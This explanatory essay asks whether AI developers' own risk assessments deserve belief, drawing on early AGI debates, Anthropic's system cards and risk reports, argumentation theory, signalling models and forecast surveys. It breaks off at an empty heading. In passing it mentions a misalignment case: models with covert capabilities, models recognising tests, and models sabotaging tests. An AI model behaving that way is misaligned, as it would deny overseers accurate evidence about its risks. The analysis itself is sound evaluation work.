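# Whether AI Developers' Own Risk Assessments Can Be Believed

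## The dispute over whether AI builders can judge AI risk

Developers, the researchers and companies that build advanced general AI systems, also write the main assessments of how dangerous those systems are. A self-assessment is a developer's own judgement of the risk from a system it is building or has built. Since at least 2008, people in and around the field have argued about how far others should believe self-assessments. Some hold that a person committed to building a system is a poor judge of whether it is safe to build. Others reply that the quality of an argument does not depend on who makes it.

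On 22 September 2026, the American company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and its conclusions about risk. The *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (harm from a model that acts on aims its makers did not intend) as "low". Anthropic, which chose that rating, also trained and tested the model and sells it. The company's announcement of the same day, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the model's record score on Anthropic's own alignment tests alongside a running cost 40% lower than its predecessor's.

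Outsiders tested the model before release. One was METR, a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims). *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) assessed how far the model might speed up AI research, but did not assess its alignment. METR reviewed the misalignment argument four weeks after the release, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), using only Anthropic's report. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, would see more. On release day, readers therefore had to judge whether "low" was right mostly from Anthropic's reasoning, and take its word for the facts behind it.

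Anthropic had a conflict of interest here because it stood to gain or lose depending on what it concluded, whether or not its conclusion was biased. Assessors can also be biased without lying, since people engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely believe their conclusions even though their wishes influence them. Builders may also have been optimists before they became builders. That would be a selection effect, in which groups differ because of who joins them rather than how membership changes people.

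Three weeks before the Opus release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. This does not fit well with the crude suspicion that the company will always say whatever sounds safest. The higher rating looks like a statement against interest, which listeners often trust more because it goes against the speaker's interests. It is hard to say how much the rating hurt Anthropic, since the company released both models anyway, though it limited Mythos to vetted users.

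### Yudkowsky's abandoned plans

The dispute began among a few individuals, years before any company published a system card. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* how he gave up his plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of such systems. By his account, he had noticed the safety problem by about 2001 but kept planning anyway. In late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals and concluded that, to the extent they were coherent at all, they would have been fatal. He also saw that he had used all his careful arguments for continuing to justify what he already meant to do.

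Yudkowsky gave several reasons why he had not stopped sooner. One was status. AGI researchers and their audiences respected people who had code, or at least said they were ready to write it, and anyone who said "I'm not ready" immediately lost standing. Another was that some dangers felt real to him and others did not. AGI researchers can vividly imagine a rival beating them, and founders can imagine running out of money, but he doubted that they could imagine their own mistake killing everyone as vividly. He thought this was why they were so quick to answer that delay only lets people who care even less about safety get there first. He had once said such things himself. He drew from this the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

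Under this rule, before building a system, developers must have a safety design, which is a worked-out reason to expect that the finished system will not cause serious harm. Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI.

The essay is weak evidence about developers in general. It relies on Yudkowsky's memory of his own thinking, which he extended to other people by a guess that he himself flagged as unsafe. A commenter signing as "Ben G", evidently the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, objected to his claim about status, pointing out that trying to understand a problem before writing code is simply theoretical research, which a good part of academic AI does. Yudkowsky also stopped in the end, so commitment to a project does not hide its dangers forever. But he had no product, and the pressures he describes would presumably affect someone with investors more strongly. He mentions investors only in passing.

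Another commenter asked Yudkowsky how much such large past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. He answered that they had made him hold AI ideas to a much higher standard and had kept him from writing code so far. He said that anyone can easily write in a confident or doubtful style, so a reader should look at what a person does.

Shane Legg, who two years later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a different objection. He took Yudkowsky to be proposing to solve the safety problem completely before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because people who work on safety without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. Their work will also probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful group will not be first. Yudkowsky replied that safety can't be added to a finished design because it determines which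 designs are acceptable. As for the race, he said that nobody can see what the problem requires while focusing on how much time is left.

Legg was not persuaded, because he saw Yudkowsky's group as one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers Legg mentioned AGI safety to thought the idea was nuts. If somebody was going to switch on an AGI, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He therefore thought the sensible aim was to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible.

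If Legg was right that safety knowledge comes from work on real designs, then builders know things that outsiders do not, and readers who ignore builders lose that knowledge. But Yudkowsky had just explained the thought behind Legg's point about rivals as a product of fear, so a reader can treat it as a symptom or answer it as an argument. An unnamed commenter in the same thread came close to settling the matter by saying that cutting precautions because a competitor is more reckless can be sound reasoning, but goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. The reasoning depends on the builder's own estimates of their care, the rival's carelessness and the odds of winning.

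### Goertzel asks for the argument

Goertzel (2010) set out the opposing case at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, posted in October 2010. He disclosed that he was building an AGI system, OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute had helped to fund in 2008, and that he had held the title of director of research at the institute. He wrote the post after commenters influenced by the institute told him they hoped his project would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

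He used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could find no clear statement of the argument for it, so he put together a version with four premises from conversations and online writings, and gave his view of each premise.

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced.
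- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might quickly drift to something with little respect for them. He thought human values fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
- A hard takeoff, in which an AGI rapidly improves itself beyond human control, is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level. He thought it possible, but very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected the path to that point to be somewhat gradual.
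- A hard takeoff that starts without a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist. Here he had no strong sense of the probability at all.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he doubted that anyone could meet the demand for proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which may change; "safety" is too vague to state exactly; and a system that reaches high intelligence on limited computing power will, he suspected, always be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their thinking, form a theory from the results, and let humanity decide then whether to go on or pause. He added that waiting would also do harm, because people were dying of things that advanced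 AI might cure.

This is a strong reply to people who had called his work equivalent to mass killing, but it is weaker as a self-assessment. Goertzel shows that one argument for disaster rests on doubtful premises, but he gives no positive reason to expect OpenCog to be safe, and he says he does not know whether the most important premise is true. A safety design also need not be a proof, so doubts about provable safety don't settle whether a builder should have a worked-out reason for confidence before starting.

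The institute conceded part of Goertzel's complaint in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a correspondence from January to March of that year between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. Goertzel recalled pressing its members on the Scary Idea for years. When they told him that a random mind would be unfriendly, he answered that nobody was proposing to build one. He planned to give a roughly human-like mind friendly-looking goals and raise it with care. They then fell back, he said, on "better safe than sorry", which is a much weaker claim. He asked the institute to repudiate the idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the view was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised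 to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments.

Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. If it came down to his intuition against someone else's, he said, he would probably follow his own. But the builder then decides whether an argument is more than intuition, and the builder has the most to lose by saying that it is. By April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), the two had moved on to whether advanced AIs would tend to share certain goals whatever their makers intended.

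### Yampolskiy's charge

Yudkowsky had written mainly about pride and fear, but Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, focused on money and careers in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He catalogued the reasons people dismiss AI risk, one of which was that AI researchers and companies depend on unobstructed development for their funding, reputation, prestige and stock options. He called their conflict of interest "unquestionable" and said that any ethics panel would flag it. He cited tobacco companies, which had assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies, which had rejected concerns about climate change despite knowing better. He concluded that the burden of proof lies with the developer.

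He also argued that most experts in AI are not experts in AI safety, just as someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. This counts directly against the advantage that Legg's argument would give builders, and it would apply even to a developer with no money at stake.

The conflict of interest is hard to deny, but Yampolskiy does not measure its effect on developers' risk estimates. The tobacco and oil cases show that an industry can mislead the public about its products, but not how often industries do so or how far wrong a typical AI developer's estimate is. He also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced, which makes it too easy to attribute any informed disagreement to bias. No developer could meet his burden of proof if it were taken literally, because he thinks the most anyone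 can hope to show is some non-zero probability of safe behaviour.

### From opinions to company documents

When Goertzel and Muehlhauser corresponded, OpenCog was perhaps half built and no product release depended on anyone's opinion of its safety. Developers have since begun putting such opinions in formal documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible duties under Anthropic's framework. They argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

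Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the basis for the "low" in the Opus 5.5 system card. It divides the misalignment case into eight numbered claims, for instance that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The report is much closer to the written argument that Goertzel wanted from his critics, but here the builder wrote it. Much of its support comes from experience with earlier models and tests on finished ones, which is closer to Goertzel's programme of building and studying than to Yudkowsky's demand for a safety design beforehand.

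Anyone could evaluate Goertzel's four premises by reasoning alone, but a reader of the *Risk Report* has to take a great many test results on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the current version of Anthropic's framework, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the framework relies on flexibility and a "strong argument" and that the company can change it at any time, so everything depends on trust.

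### Disregard, discount, or judge the argument

People in this dispute tend to run together three different claims about what a reader should do with a rating like Anthropic's "low".

The most severe position is that readers should disregard a developer's risk assessment because a developer committed to building AI, especially one without a safety design, cannot judge the danger. Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof leans toward this position. But anyone who holds it consistently must also disregard a developer's report of more danger than before, such as Anthropic's on 1 September.

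A milder claim is that readers should discount the rating, letting it change their beliefs less because of who made it. *Claude Mythos* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an example of weighing a source this way. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, saying that attackers could use it to break into almost any software. Mowshowitz wrote that he was taking the company's word for this because it had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs, the largest technology firms were cooperating, and a false claim would quickly have backfired. These reasons do not justify believing every statement Anthropic makes. Anyone who discounts a developer's claims has to specify how much, and for which kinds of claim.

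The third claim, which is closest to Goertzel's, is that the reader should judge only the argument. Its best support is screening off, which means that once a reader knows the full argument and data, the speaker's identity adds no information. Goertzel's post comes fairly close to this case because it states all his reasons. For the *Risk Report*, the company ran many of the tests itself on models that only it can fully inspect, so a reader who wants to judge the argument alone must first decide whether to believe the results.

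## How an assessor's interest should change what a reader believes

A reader who distrusts Anthropic's "low" rating because Anthropic sells the model seems to commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. A claim's origin does not settle whether it is true. According to Wikipedia's *Ad hominem*, fallacious personal attacks are a type of genetic fallacy. One of them is the circumstantial ad hominem, in which a critic points to something like the speaker's job or wealth instead of answering the argument.

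Many philosophers of argument now find this rule too strict. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock denies that the fallacy exists. In *Personal attack in argumentation*, Walton (2012) holds that motives and character are sometimes relevant, although he considers personal attacks dangerous.

In Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), a parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that the parent smokes. Walton thinks the child has a good point if it only doubts the parent's sincerity, but commits a fallacy if it concludes that the argument is worthless, because the parent may have excellent evidence about diseased lungs. Similarly, Anthropic's sales can be a reason to rely less on its rating, but they cannot show that the model is dangerous.

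Walton uses "circumstantial" for a clash between what people say and what they do, which is a different charge from having a financial interest. AI developers face both charges. A company that sells a model and calls it low-risk has a financial interest, but its words and actions agree. A company that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI and builds it anyway is like a parent who smokes but tells a child not to. Walton would ask whether the company can explain the inconsistency. The parent might say that nicotine is addictive, and the company might say that a more careless rival would build the system instead. If the explanation is poor, listeners have reason to doubt that the company means its warning, but this doesn't give them a reason to think AI is safe.

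A speaker's interest also bears more on an argument's premises than on the inference drawn from them. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that listeners often accept premises on the speaker's word, because people are generally truthful when they have nothing to gain. A vested interest weakens that presumption. Bondy doubts that it can ever count against the step from premises to conclusion, which listeners can examine for themselves. Most readers of a system card must take the premise "the model did not sabotage our tests" on trust, but any competent reader can check whether it follows that the risk is low.

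### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) puts the idea of judging only the argument into mathematical form. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the listener should trust the geologist only slightly more, if at all.

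He explained this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thought expert opinion worked the same way. The truth of a claim affects how good the arguments for it are, and good arguments affect what experts believe. So a person who knows the argument learns nothing further about the truth from the expert's belief:

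P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The post is about authority, but its reasoning also applies to interest, as long as interest affects only what the speaker believes. Suppose a developer's hopes make it more confident than its evidence warrants. A reader who has all the evidence can ignore that confidence and work out the risk directly.

Yudkowsky attached two conditions, that the listener can follow the argument and that the argument includes everything the speaker relied on. Even then, he thought the listener should give authority some weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence and may have intuitions that take decades to acquire. This is some reason to trust builders, who have worked with the systems they assess. It also means a reader can rarely judge an argument entirely without regard to who made it.

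A developer's risk assessment is even harder to judge when the developer has no safety design. A developer who has one can publish it, and outsiders can look for mistakes. Without it, readers have less of an argument to examine and must rely more on trust in the developer.

### Tests that the assessor chose

The speaker's interest also remains relevant after a reader has examined the argument if that interest affected what was published. A developer usually decides which tests to run, when to stop and what to report, so a reassuring document may reflect both the system's safety and the developer's choices.

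Yudkowsky's post contains an example with this structure, though he used it for another purpose. Two dice land independently, so knowing one result doesn't help anyone guess the other. But someone who knows that they add up to seven and that one shows six can work out that the other shows one. A reassuring report is like the total. Once a reader has seen it, learning how hard the assessor was trying to reassure people changes how much of the reassurance must have come from the system.

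The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe system passes any one test 95% of the time, a dangerous system passes half the time, and a reader starts with a 20% belief that the system is dangerous. If the assessor names one test in advance and the system passes, the reader's estimate should fall to about 12%. Now suppose the assessor runs four independent tests and publishes only one that the system passed. A dangerous system will pass at least one of the four about 94% of the time, so the estimate should fall only to 19%. The published result is true, and an outsider who repeated that test might well get the same answer, but it is nearly worthless as evidence because the reader can't see the other three results.

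A developer's choice of tests can skew its risk assessment even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will seek out experts favourable to her side. The juror can sensibly give an expert's testimony less weight for that reason, even if the expert is free of psychological bias. A developer can remove much of the problem by committing to its tests beforehand and publishing every result, or by letting somebody else choose the tests.

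### Judging experts from the outside

Outsiders can try to settle a technical dispute themselves or judge how reliable the disputants are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes these as the two broad options and notes that philosophers have mostly favored judging reliability, because experts know so much more than novices. The standard treatment is Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice can reasonably prefer one of two experts who disagree.

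Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Much of a system card is esoteric even to AI researchers, who may understand a test's methods but are novices about its results because they have no access to the records of what happened.

Novices can still learn something from how experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that polish is a poor guide because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can sound well informed. A developer's published replies to its critics are therefore worth reading, but a company that can afford good writers has an advantage unrelated to safety.

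Novices can also look at credentials and count how many other experts agree, but Goldman shows that counting can mislead. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second expert's agreement is further evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

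Inside an AI company, fifty employees who read and accept the same internal summary provide little more evidence than one. An employee who went through the raw results looking for errors adds much more. METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's report to go on, so they could catch a bad inference in its misalignment argument but would have had trouble catching a false result.

Goldman suspected that track records may be the novice's best evidence for judging experts. Almost nobody today can check a prediction that an eclipse will occur in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will be able to. An expert whose predictions keep coming true evidently knows something. Developers can build a track record by predicting, for example, whether a model will resist a particular kind of misuse. It is harder to build one on catastrophic risk, because a developer that puts the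 risk at 1% and a critic who puts it at 10% both expect that a catastrophe probably won't happen.

The remaining kind of evidence Goldman discusses is the experts' interests. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, none that the other is, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the unbiased one more. He cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice who consults more experts in that field will only hear the same bias again.

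### Bias is too easy to allege

Bias is a problematic argument because anyone can find a bias to point to. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander observed in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that people might favour moon colonies because they grew up on science fiction or oppose them because they dislike technology. Since people notice the biases that hurt their own side and overlook the rest, each camp can explain away the other without discussing the merits of moon colonies. Developers have money and status at stake in AI, but a critic who has built a career on warnings also has something to lose if the danger turns out to be small.

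Alexander thought it fair to raise a bias in public if it is surprising, if someone can measure it, or if a less biased source is available. Readers already know that AI companies sell AI, so pointing it out tells them little. The case for discounting the companies' risk assessments therefore depends more on measuring the bias's effect and on finding other assessors.

Ballantyne also warns against circular reasoning. A person may think that because they are right and their opponent is equally well informed, only bias can explain the disagreement. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent. Readers need evidence of bias that does not depend on already knowing who is right.

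In an example Ballantyne borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, a listener at a school music contest hears the man in the next seat insist that Aksel played better than Kirsten, then learns that the man is Aksel's father. The listener can discount his opinion without being certain who played better. Ballantyne then makes the father a professional contest judge, specially trained to resist favouritism. The listener can no longer simply assume that the man's view is distorted because he is Aksel's father.

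A developer might say that its technical knowledge and internal reviews work like the father's training. But Mizrahi argues from empirical evidence in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so knowledge alone is not enough. The developer would need to show that its reviews change conclusions.

Alexander also found it hard to say whether involved parties deserve less trust or more, since they tend to know more. In one of his examples, King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, and it would be monstrous to discount the Jew's view because he has more at stake. A commenter, "Jiro", replied that many of these cases are about whose preferences count, whereas the danger of cigarettes is a question of fact. AI risk is closer to the cigarette case, so being affected by the answer gives a developer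 no special authority over it. But the developer may still have better information, which a reader has to weigh against its interest.

### A worked example

A reader can make this weighing explicit with probability theory. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI developer. Suppose a reader thinks a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an assessor then either calls it "low risk" or issues a warning.

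If 80 of 100 systems are safe and 20 are dangerous, an independent assessor who rates 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones "low risk" will give that rating to 72 safe systems and 4 dangerous ones. A reader who sees the rating should therefore put the chance of danger at 4 in 76, or about 5%.

If 20 of 100 AI systems are dangerous, an assessor with an interest in reassurance might call 98% of the safe ones and 70% of the dangerous ones "low risk." About 78 safe systems and 14 dangerous ones would then get the label, so it would lower the probability that a system is dangerous only from 20% to about 15%.

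| Assessor | Says "low risk" of safe systems | Says "low risk" of dangerous systems | Danger after "low risk" | Danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 5% | 67% |
| Gains by reassuring | 98% | 70% | 15% | 79% |
| Also gains by warning | 80% | 60% | 16% | 33% |

An interested assessor's finding of "low risk" is still some evidence. A reader could justify disregarding it only by believing that the assessor says "low risk" as often about dangerous systems as about safe ones, in which case the reader's estimate would stay at 20%.

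An outside review can replace a self-assessment only if the reviewers see enough to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Suppose an outsider with no stake but very little access says "low risk" about 60% of safe systems and 40% of dangerous ones. Hearing "low risk" from this outsider should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous to about 14%, almost the same as hearing it from the well-informed interested party.

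A warning, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from an assessor who gains by reassuring people. That assessor warns about only 2% of safe systems, so its warning raises the chance of danger to about 79%, compared with 67% for a warning from the independent assessor. This is the reasoning behind giving extra weight to a statement against interest. But the public can't rely on getting such a warning, because this assessor reassures people about roughly 70% of dangerous systems.

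The extra weight disappears if the assessor also gains by warning. A warning might win a company attention, suggest that its product is unusually powerful, or encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals. Suppose such an assessor warns about 40% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. Its warning raises the chance of danger only to about 33%. A reader who can't tell whether an assessor has this motive, and thinks it equally likely either way, should put the chance of danger at about 44%. A reader therefore has to work out what a company's interest is before giving it credit for speaking against that interest. Companies' actual warnings differ a good deal in how far they go against the company's interest.

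### Cheap talk

Real assessors choose their words knowing how readers will interpret them, whereas the assessors considered so far had fixed habits. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender can say anything without direct loss and the receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into bands and in effect reveals only which band the truth is in. The messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

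A simple case shows why the messages become vague. Suppose a system's risk is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The reader wants to estimate the score correctly. The developer wants the reader's estimate to be ten points too low, and dislikes estimates above and below that target equally. Exact reports cannot work, because if readers believed them, the developer would subtract ten points, and readers would learn to add them back.

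A developer's report can still be believed if it is limited to two words, "low" for scores below 70 and "high" for scores above. A reader estimates 35 on hearing "low" and 85 on hearing "high", the middle of each band. A developer whose true score is 70 would like the reader to believe 60, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers with lower scores prefer "low" and those with higher scores prefer "high", so no developer gains by using the wrong word.

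But "low" now covers seven tenths of the scale. The dividing line is at 50 plus twice the gap between what the developer wants the reader to believe and the truth. When the gap reaches 25 points, "low" covers the whole scale and the reader learns nothing from it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, parties with identical interests can communicate fully, while parties with directly opposed interests can't convey any information to each other.

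An AI company shares part of the public's interest in knowing how risky its model is, because it would suffer if the model caused a catastrophe. But it collects the profits from a release while other people bear much of the possible harm, so it may accept a risk that they would refuse. Readers should treat an unverifiable rating of "low" risk from the company as some evidence, though probably weaker evidence than the same rating from a body that bore the harm and had nothing to sell.

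### When silence is bad news

Unlike a rating, which may be cheap talk, a test result can be verified if outsiders can reproduce it. A different family of models begins with Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that these models assume people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If so, a reader can learn a lot from silence.

In a simple example, every developer has taken a test that scores danger from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. Readers know that every developer has taken it, and publishing the score takes no money or effort. If readers assumed an average score of 3 for any developer that stayed silent, those with a 1 or a 2 would publish. Readers would then realise that silence meant 3, 4 or 5 and assume a 4, so developers with a 3 would publish too. Those with a 4 would then publish to avoid being taken for a 5.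 Only developers with a 5 would stay silent, and readers would know their score.

This reasoning fails if readers don't know whether a result exists. Suppose only half of the developers took the test. Silence might then mean a bad score or no score, so readers should assume a score of about 3.4 for a silent developer. Developers that scored a 4 or a 5 therefore do better by saying nothing. This also gives a developer that expects a bad score a reason not to take the test.

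Silence is also weaker evidence when publishing could do real harm. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous biology task could help an attacker, and some results would reveal trade secrets. These reasons are sometimes genuine, but they are always convenient for a developer that would rather not publish. Finally, the chain depends on readers noticing what is missing, and most people who see a rating in the news will not compare the list of tests with last year's.

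Readers should be most suspicious of a missing test result when they know that the test took place, the developer could publish the result safely, and the developer has published similar results before. If a company reports a particular test for three models in a row and leaves it out for the fourth, a reader should want to know why. If the company has never mentioned the test, its silence is much weaker grounds for suspicion. Most published risk assessments fall between disclosures that outsiders can fully verify and claims that a company could falsify without consequence. Outsiders can check some of the claims, and a company that lies about the rest risks exposure.

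### When builders sincerely believe the risk is low

Developers can object that this gets cause and effect backwards. They build AI because they have already concluded that the risk is acceptable, and people who think it is too dangerous don't build it. On this view, building AI is no more reason to doubt the developers' conclusion than walking across a bridge is reason to doubt the walker's belief that it is sound.

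Building AI does not by itself prove that the builder's judgement is distorted. If surveys find that builders worry less than other researchers, the reason could be that people who worry less are more likely to become builders. But that doesn't mean readers should take builders' opinions at face value.

To see why, suppose that ten assessors with nothing to gain are each deciding whether to build a system. Each is as accurate as the independent assessor described earlier, who wrongly says "low risk" about 20% of dangerous systems, and their errors are independent. Any of them who concludes that the risk is low is free to start building. If the system is dangerous, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will wrongly conclude that the risk is low. A reader who learns that some competent person considers the risk low and has begun building should therefore lower their estimate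 of the chance that the system is dangerous only from 20% to about 18%. The same opinion from an assessor picked at random would have lowered it to 5%.

All ten assessors in this example are sincere and able, and none has a conflict of interest. The builder's opinion is weak evidence because the reader would probably have heard it from somebody whether or not it was right. A reader can correct for this by asking what the people who decided not to build thought, and why. How the builder came to the project doesn't weaken the builder's argument. If the argument is complete and the reader can check it, screening off applies as before.

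The objection is also stronger for a founder's original belief than for a company's later judgements. A founder may have decided that AI was safe enough before earning anything from it, but Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 after training it, so the company's interest came before that judgement.

Not every builder thinks the risk is low. Someone who builds AGI for Legg's reason, that somebody will switch one on anyway, may expect disaster. Yudkowsky says that his own plan to build AGI affected his reasoning about the danger.

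### Selection, motivated reasoning and lying

How much to discount a developer's claims, and which ones, depends on what has gone wrong.

If the only problem is selection, meaning that people who think the risk is small are more likely to become AI engineers, readers should discount agreement among engineers. A hundred engineers agreeing that the risk is small may reflect little more than who chose the job. Selection alone gives readers no reason to doubt the engineers' test results, or to increase the discount as the engineers' shares become more valuable. Asking people who left the field or never joined it will help correct for selection, but asking more engineers won't.

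Readers should adjust differently for motivated reasoning. People who want a particular answer can report every number truthfully and still misinterpret them. They may look hard for flaws in an alarming test but accept a reassuring one without checking it, or stop investigating once the results look good. Readers should therefore trust the data more than the conclusion, and be most careful where the evidence is ambiguous. The conclusion is more credible if the developer says beforehand which result would change its mind, or if people without a stake interpret the same data.

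Deliberate misstatement also puts the data in doubt, but mainly the data that nobody else can check, because a company that intends to lie will prefer claims about internal records to claims that a customer could easily disprove. Goldman treats lying and sincere distortion as separate ways in which an interest can make an expert less trustworthy, and a large discount is not necessarily an accusation of fraud. If the independent assessor started lying in one out of every twenty cases in which it found danger, its "low risk" would still bring the reader's estimate down to about 6%. To make its reassurances as weak as those of the interested assessor in the example, it would have to lie in about five out of every eight such cases. Lying that often would be hard to hide for long in a company with many employees, whereas motivated reasoning could produce the same discount without any deliberate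 deception.

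## Surveys comparing AI builders' views with those of others

If commitment to building AI shapes people's beliefs about it, builders should see AI differently from other well-informed people. Surveys can test this, although any difference they find could come from selection, motivated reasoning or better knowledge. The earliest data are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

### When builders expect human-level AI

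The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected public predictions about human-level AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sorted the predictors by field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes the statements since 2000 to 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. The group's *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI by 2033, and the median researcher in other parts of AI by 2051.

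*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reported that 11 of the 13 AGI researchers (about 85%) expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. The data are rough. Grace explained that a colleague had sorted the predictors into groups quickly, mostly from what he knew of them, and probably knew some of their predictions already. The predictions were also made at different times over at least 12 years.

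AI Impacts thinks selection probably explains part of the gap. In its model, people who are optimistic for reasons unrelated to what they know are more likely to enter the field. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 AI researchers are equally well informed and that temperament alone spreads their forecasts evenly between 2030 and 2070. If the 100 with the earliest forecasts go into AGI research, the median forecast will be 2032 among AGI researchers and 2052 among the rest. This 20-year gap would exist even though neither group knew more and the work had changed nobody's mind. The median for all 1,000 is 2050, so a reader correcting for selection should stay close to the larger group's median.

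But expertise could produce the same gap. AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see progress before others do, in which case readers should give their forecasts more weight. Or they may be overoptimistic about their own projects, as people usually are. Grace considered whether the spread of the predictions could distinguish between these explanations. Overoptimism might shorten everyone's forecast by the same fraction, selection would make the AGI researchers' forecasts look like the earliest ones from AI researchers, and expertise might rule out some dates or narrow the range. She concluded that all of these would look much alike and roughly fit the data.

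Later surveys offer weak evidence that AGI researchers' earlier forecasts reflected expertise. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when there will be an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the answers as 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The wider field moved 19 years towards the date that AGI researchers had given, as it would if they had seen something early. However, optimists with no special knowledge also look good when progress happens to be fast. The date also depends heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2098.

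None of this measures how dangerous builders think AI is. A bias towards early dates for AGI is not evidence of a bias towards low estimates of its risk. Someone who expects AGI soon may be more afraid of it, because there is less time to prepare. The incentives also differ, since a founder raising money gains by saying that AGI is near, while a company selling a model gains by saying that the model is safe.

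### Whether builders see less danger

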